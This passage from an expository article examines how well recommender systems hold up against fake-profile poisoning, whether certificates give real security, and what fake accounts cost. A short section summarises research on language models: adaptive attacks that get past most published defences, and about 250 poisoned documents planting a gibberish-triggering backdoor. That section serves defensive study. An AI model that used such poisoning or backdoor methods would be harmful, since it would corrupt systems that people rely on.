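An attacker rarely knows which recommender a service uses, so she has to design fake user profiles on a substitute and hope they work on the real one. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a way to make such profiles work better on unfamiliar recommenders, and tested it against three defences. The first detects and removes fake users. The second, APT, adds fake users during training to make the recommender more robust. The third, PamaCF, disturbs the recommender's internal values during training, by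 a different amount for each user. The table shows the share of users who saw at least one of five target films in their top ten recommendations, with 60 fake profiles among about 6,000 genuine ones.

| Recommender | Attack | No defence | Removing fakes | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | Older | 1.25% | 1.21% | 1.13% | 1.19% |
| BPR | Improved | 1.81% | 1.62% | 1.54% | 1.46% |
| LightGCN | Older | 1.86% | 1.84% | 1.70% | 1.67% |
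| LightGCN | Improved | 2.59% | 2.41% | 2.53% | 2.16% |

All the defences helped a little, but the improved attack still reached more users against the best defence than the older attack did with no defence in place. Some of these users would have seen one of the films even without an attack, so the figures overstate what the attacker gained.

PamaCF comes from *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*. The paper's theory gives no bound that holds for every attack, so these results do not contradict it.

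Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024), in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, treat recommendation as matrix completion, filling in the missing ratings in a table of users and items. Common methods minimise the squared error, so a rating 4 stars away from the prediction counts sixteen times as much as one 1 star away. This gives extreme fake ratings a lot of influence. Archimbaud and colleagues use a penalty that puts less weight on large errors, and they allow only whole numbers of stars as predictions. They found the method robust to nuke attacks injected into MovieLens 100K.

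They prefer this to deleting suspicious ratings beforehand, because an ordinary outlier test might discard every 1-star or 5-star rating. But their evidence covers only the attacks they tried. An attacker who knew about the penalty could choose ratings only a star or two from the honest ones, which the method is less likely to discount.

### Attacks on language models

Defences of language models have a similar history. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers on most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

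Another experiment from the same year matters more for the theorems because it concerns how much data an attacker has to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the share of its data that had to be poisoned was more than twenty times smaller.

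A proof that allowed for a fixed share of bad data would more than cover this attack. A training method that could tolerate 0.1% of its documents being bad, for example, could withstand 1,000 bad documents in a million, or a million in a billion. The experiment shows that ordinary training has no such tolerance for this kind of damage, so a developer can't assume that an attacker who controls only a tiny share of a huge dataset is harmless.

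The experiment doesn't refute the existing fixed-share theorems, though. Kearns and Li's theorem, for instance, concerns the error rate on ordinary inputs, and a model can have a very low error rate on those and still contain the backdoor if honest users almost never type the trigger phrase.

The theorems about targeted attacks fit the result better. Hanneke and colleagues found that the achievable error is of the order of d × η, where d is the VC dimension and η is the corrupted share. If 250 of N documents are bad, η is 250/N, so the error is of the order of 250 × d/N. In the experiment, the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size. If d also grows roughly in proportion to model size, d/N stays about the same, and so does the harm that 250 documents can do. The comparison is loose, because the theorem describes the worst case for classifiers, but it suggests why a bigger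 dataset did not help.

Certificates that count poisoned examples would suit this threat, since the number of poisoned examples they must cover stays at about 250 however large the dataset is. But with partition voting, 250 poisoned documents can change 250 votes, so the developer would need at least 501 separately trained models. With 501, each model would train on about 0.2% of the data, and all of them would have to agree.

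### A recommender with a risk guarantee

De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, attacked a recommender that has a proved guarantee. Several of them had helped design it in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025). The recommender limits how often people see videos they don't want, using the "Not Interested" button that many services provide.

The system estimates how likely each user is to reject each video and filters out the riskiest ones. It decides how strict the filter should be by looking at a sample of Q users. If R is the average share of rejected videos in their lists, the system chooses the loosest filter for which

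*(Q × R + 1) / (Q + 1) ≤ α*

where α is the largest acceptable share. The theorem then says that a new user's list will contain, on average, at most a share α of unwanted videos. It assumes that new users resemble those in the sample. To replace the videos it has filtered out, the system shows ones that the user has watched before without rejecting them.

Suppose α is 1% and the sample has 4,000 users. If 40 of them reject everything they see, they alone bring the average to 1%, and the filter has to become much stricter for everyone. On Kuaishou, the video platform whose data De Toni and colleagues used, honest users reject only about 0.002% of videos. If 1% of users rejected a tenth of what they saw, they would account for about fifty times as many rejections as everyone else combined.

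De Toni and colleagues simulated groups of users who attacked a video recommender by rejecting videos, while the system was trying to reduce unwanted videos by 25%. Forty users who rejected no more than 1% of their videos reduced the quality of other people's recommendations by up to 20%. Quality was measured by nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant items near the top of a list. These attackers had to know the system's own risk estimates, which outsiders normally can't see. With that knowledge, about eight users who each rejected a tenth of their videos reduced quality by around 10%. When they instead rejected videos with many likes, they reduced it by about 2%.

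The theorem held throughout, and honest users saw even fewer unwanted videos than its limit allowed, but in the worst case 80% of their recommendations were videos they had already seen. A system that shows people only videos they already know and like satisfies this guarantee very well, just as a product page that always shows a rating of 3.0 satisfies a limit on damage.

The attackers could not suppress a particular type of video. When they rejected only videos from one category, that category lost no more exposure than when they rejected the same number of videos at random, because the formula counts rejections regardless of which videos were rejected.

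De Toni and colleagues argue that coordinated users can only strengthen the guarantee. This seems right for users who reject more than honest users do, but fake accounts that never reject anything would weaken the guarantee by lowering R and loosening the filter. If they made up half of the sample, honest users could see up to about twice the permitted share of unwanted videos. This would not disprove the theorem, because the attack violates its assumption that new users resemble the sample.

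As a remedy, the researchers give each user a separate filter based only on that user's own feedback, so attackers can spoil only their own recommendations. Under the strongest attack, this raised nDCG by as much as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and removed almost all of the repeats. However, separate filters require more data from each person. By the formula above, even a user who never rejects anything would have to provide 99 observations before the system could guarantee a limit of 1%. For new users, De Toni and colleagues suggest starting with a standard setting or borrowing one from similar users.

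### Whether certificates make a system secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide more of an appearance of security than actual security. They object that an altered input can also receive a certificate, and they point out that most certificates for images cover small changes to pixel values but not rotations. Turning a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels a lot, although a person would hardly notice. This attack does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem's budget does not include rotations.

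A certificate can save an attacker time. If a system publishes a certificate that no change shorter than 1.16 will alter its answer, she can skip the shorter changes and concentrate her search just beyond that length. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Publishing the certificate doesn't weaken the guarantee, since every change shorter than 1.16 still fails.

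People who build certificates have a good reply to the point about altered inputs. Suppose an attacker can move a picture a distance of at most 1, and the altered picture has a certificate that extends to 1.16. The original is within that range, so it would have received the same answer, which means the attack hasn't changed the answer. An attack can produce a wrong answer with a certificate only if it moves the picture at least as far as the certificate extends.

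Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate guarantees the same answer if the operator knows how much an attacker can alter the input, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the operator can know this. A bank that receives photographs of cheques, for example, has no obvious way to tell how much someone has altered them.

A certificate doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Researchers can report certified accuracy because they know the right answer for each test image, but an operator doesn't know it for a new image. Cullen and colleagues even say that an operator gets reliable information only when a certificate is missing.

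### What an experiment can establish

A single successful attack refutes a claim about all attacks if it stays within the stated budget and does the kind of damage that the claim excludes. None of the attacks on systems with proofs met both conditions. An attack that met both would mean that the proof contains a mistake or that the program differs from the system the proof describes.

Failed attacks can't prove that a defence is robust against every attack, but they provide some evidence. If researchers draw 300 attacks at random from one family, such as average attacks with different filler films, and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the attacks in that family would succeed. This helps estimate the risk from careless attackers, but a careful attacker can test her profiles on a copy of the system first and use one of the few that work, or try another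 family.

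## Evidence from live services on the cost of fake accounts

Nearly all the guarantees for recommenders hold only up to a certain number of fake users or votes, or a certain share of fake profiles. No theorem can establish whether an attacker could exceed that limit, because that depends on how hard the service makes it to open an account. If accounts cost almost nothing, a proof that covers a thousand fake accounts offers little protection.

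### Known cases of manipulation

In 2002, Amazon's page for a spiritual guide by the televangelist Pat Robertson listed a sex manual among the items that people interested in the book had also looked at. Amazon compiled these suggestions automatically from what visitors viewed and bought. According to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, the company investigated, concluded that the link did not come from hundreds of customers visiting both pages, and removed it. Because page views counted as well as purchases, the people responsible may not have spent any money. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) mentions at least two occasions on which Amazon found abuse of its recommenders, and notes that some eBay members bought good feedback from others.

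The trade in Digg votes is better documented because the sellers advertised. TechTaxi's *Site claims to pay users for submitting stories* (2006) reported that in 2006 a service called User/Submitter offered Digg users 10 cents per vote and charged its clients $20 plus $1 per vote. The journalist Annalee Newitz tested the service with a blog of crowd photographs created for the purpose. After four and a half hours on Digg, the blog had only its initial vote. Newitz then paid for votes, and it reached the front page, according to Writers Write's *Wired Reporter Buys Votes on Digg* (2007). By 2009 a company called uSocial was selling packages of 100 to 250 votes for $105 to $200, according to the Los Angeles Times' *USocial CEO* (2009). The company's founder, who had reason to exaggerate, named the US Marines and the Mormon Church as clients.

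Digg relaunched with an open beta in January 2026 and closed it two months later. Spammers had arrived within hours, attracted by the weight Google still gave to links from the site. In a statement quoted by Slashdot, Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but that "none of it was enough". Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that, besides the problem of fake accounts, Digg had failed to win enough users from established platforms.

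### Why so few cases are public

Digg's statement is unusual because a company that describes a successful attack gives customers a reason to distrust its recommendations and shows other attackers what works. Attackers also have no reason to publish, so most public cases come from pranks, journalists' tests and sellers' advertising.

The operator may not know about an attack. Lam and Riedl, whose research group runs the MovieLens film recommender, expected the usual accuracy measures to miss most attacks. If an attack shifts 100 out of 10,000 predictions by a full star, the average error changes by at most 0.01 of a star. They worried that MovieLens might already be under attack. The small number of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

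### What an account costs

Prices are easier to observe because sellers of fake accounts publish them. Most platforms text a code to each new user's phone. Sellers operate thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers to receive these codes for other people. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The table shows averages from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, with country prices for the year to July 2025.

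| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

Prices are low partly because a seller can use the same SIM card on hundreds of platforms. Selling verification codes for the popular platforms covers the cost of the card, so codes for the rest are almost pure profit. A shop that asks for a phone number therefore can't assume that each fake account costs the attacker a new phone contract.

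If a service accepts phone numbers from any country and doesn't show users where an account comes from, an attacker can also register with a Russian number for 8 cents and avoid the Japanese price. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display their phone numbers, so anyone posing as a local needs a local number. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

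These are prices for a single text message, and a working account can cost more. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large seller and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index weights its averages by the number of verifications on offer. These averages may differ from what buyers pay.

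The price of a fake account overstates the cost of some attacks, because one account can act many times. A study from 2022 found that €10 bought about 10,000 likes, or a tenth of a cent each. DSybil's guarantee limits the number of fake votes per item, so the cost of buying a vote matters more for DSybil than the cost of owning an account.

### What removal counts leave out

Platforms publish how many fake accounts they remove. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. Facebook's recent quarterly totals ranged from 687 million to 1.4 billion. For TikTok in the same quarter, Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026) gives 147.7 million, while the Pakistan Press Foundation's *TikTok removes over 22 million videos in Pakistan for community guideline breaches*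 gives 143.8 million. In the first quarter of 2026, TikTok acted against 86 million, according to the Nepali Times' *TikTok Q1 report*.

That drop could mean attackers opened fewer accounts or TikTok missed more of them. PPC Land reports the same ambiguity in an advertising trade body's analysis of Facebook, where yearly removals fell from 5.8 billion in 2022 to 2.6 billion in 2023 and then rose to 4.3 billion. The totals also don't show how long the accounts lasted, and a thousand accounts that each last a minute may do less harm than one that lasts a year.

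Meta says that its systems found 99.9% of the fake accounts it acted on before any user reported them. This figure excludes the fake accounts Meta missed, and some of the accounts it removed may have been genuine. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement on Facebook at about 91%, but this covers all kinds of violation.

An estimate of the fake accounts that remain is more useful for a proof. In its report under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta estimated that fakes made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth, although removals had risen from 692 million to 1.1 billion. If 5% of the profiles in a linear recommender were fake, the theorem would limit RMS distortion to 0.05 with only about ten ratings from Alice. But the estimate describes an average quarter across the whole service.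 The theorem requires the highest share that an attacker could reach, which past averages can't establish.

### What an outsider can learn by crawling

An attacker may also need to know what genuine users like. In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Aiolli, Conti and colleagues tested how much an attacker could learn from public web pages. They treated seven rating datasets as websites on which each item's page lists the people who rated it and each person's page lists their ratings. A program started from a target and followed links, but could open only a small share of the pages.

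The researchers tested the usefulness of the collected data by using it to find the users or items most similar to the target, then comparing the result with the true list. The program recovered up to 90% of these neighbours on a small dataset and up to 65% on a medium-sized one. One good strategy was to open the pages with the most ratings first, using the review counts that sites such as Booking.com show in their search results. Opening the pages closest to the target often worked about as well.

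The researchers then used crawled data to attack a nearest-neighbour recommender, with fake profiles equal to 5% of its users. All the attacks failed on the larger datasets and on BookCrossing, which has 1,891 users and 17,631 books, but they mostly worked on FilmTrust, which has 1,507 users and only about 2,000 films. The attacks typically raised the target's predicted rating by about a star, but this was usually not enough to put it in the top ten because other items still had higher predictions.

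Attackers also had to avoid detection. On a MovieLens dataset with 6,040 users, two simple statistical checks caught at least 84% of the fakes in four of the five types of attack. They caught at most 10% in the fifth, which copied real profiles.

Aiolli and colleagues argue that on a large service, creating fake accounts equal to even 1% of users would be too expensive. Measured prices make this doubtful. Their Netflix dataset has 480,188 users, so an attack using fake accounts equal to 5% of users needs about 24,000 accounts, which would cost about $2,900 at Amazon's average price. Posting the ratings may be harder than creating the accounts. Each fake profile in the experiment rated 5% of the catalogue, which for Netflix comes to about 21 million ratings in total, and the operator might well notice them.

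The experiment suggests that a moderately informed outsider would struggle to manipulate a large recommender with standard attacks. However, it was a simulation, and a real website could also block the crawler. The experiment also didn't test attacks optimised for incomplete data, so its results can't be used as a premise in a proof.

### Raising the price of an identity

Douceur's theorem implies that somebody has to check identities, and an operator can do this in several ways. Each makes fake accounts more expensive but also drives away some honest users.

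A sign-up fee is the simplest way to make fake accounts more expensive. A $1 fee would raise the cost of a 12-cent account about ninefold. But rating a few books benefits a person little, so many people would leave rather than pay, and those without a bank card could not join.

A shop could instead accept ratings only from buyers. Suppose Eve sells her book for $10 and the shop keeps 15%. If she buys 100 copies through fake accounts, she gets most of the money back, so 100 five-star ratings cost her about $150 plus printing and postage. A rival would have to spend $1,000 to give the book 100 one-star ratings. The rule is much more effective against attacks on a nearest-neighbour recommender, because the fake profiles must also rate other people's books. If each profile rates 50 of these at $10 each, it costs another $500. Eve could save money by choosing cheap e-books, or by returning her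 purchases if the shop still counts the ratings.

Accepting ratings only from people who bought the book on the site excludes those who borrowed it, received it as a gift or bought it elsewhere. Excluding them also weakens some guarantees, since losing half of the honest profiles hurts linear filtering as much as doubling the number of fake ones.

Phone checks cost honest users little money but require them to give the service a number that can link their activity to their name. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification, but the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributes. To benefit from those prices, a service would have to reject numbers from countries with lower prices or give their owners less influence, which would penalise honest people there.

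Checking passports could limit each person to one account. But the operator would then hold documents that a thief could steal, and people without passports would lose access. Some readers would also stop rating books about illness or divorce if the shop knew who they were.

### Real people for hire

Identity checks don't stop an attacker who pays real people. User/Submitter recruited genuine Digg users, and Boing Boing's *tricking the social* (2007) describes others who traded votes for each other's stories. The number of accounts an attacker can use then depends on how many people will accept the attacker's offer, which in 2006 was 10 cents a vote.

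Hired users can also fall outside a proof's threat model. PORE's certificate covers users who join after the operator computes it, but not people who already have accounts and change their existing ratings. The Influence Limiter of Resnick and Sami has a different weakness, because it lets an account offset harm with past help. A hired rater may already have given years of honest help, so the attacker can do harm without having done the helpful work.

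### A guarantee expressed in dollars

If a defence is guaranteed against e fake users, an attacker needs at least e + 1 accounts to exceed the guarantee, so the minimum cost is (e + 1) times the price of an account. The table illustrates this with Amazon's average account price and the Japanese price. Its first row uses the earlier PORE example with 943 honest users and samples of 50, where one of ten equally popular films is still safe against 13 fake users but none is safe against 14.

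| Guarantee | Accounts needed to exceed it | Cost at $0.12 each | Cost at $4.93 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORE: at least one film in ten is safe | 14 | $1.68 | $69 |
| Influence Limiter set for 1,000 fakes | 1,001 | $120 | $4,935 |
| Influence Limiter set for 1,000,000 fakes | 1,000,001 | $120,000 | $4.9 million |

An attack that exceeds a guarantee may still fail, and it could cost more than the table shows. If only 21% of verifications work and the attacker also pays for the failures, the first figure rises from $1.68 to $8. An order for a million accounts, as in the last row, might itself raise the price.

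An operator can also start from the attacker's budget. An attacker with $10,000 can buy about 83,000 accounts at 12 cents each or 2,000 at the Japanese price. To limit total damage to 1, a recommender has to ignore about the first 17 ratings from a perfectly accurate rater at the lower price and about the first 11 at the higher one. Making accounts 41 times as expensive therefore reduces the number of ignored ratings by only six. The price of an account matters much more in the PORE example, where 14 accounts would cost $10,000 only if each cost about $714, roughly 145 times the Japanese price.
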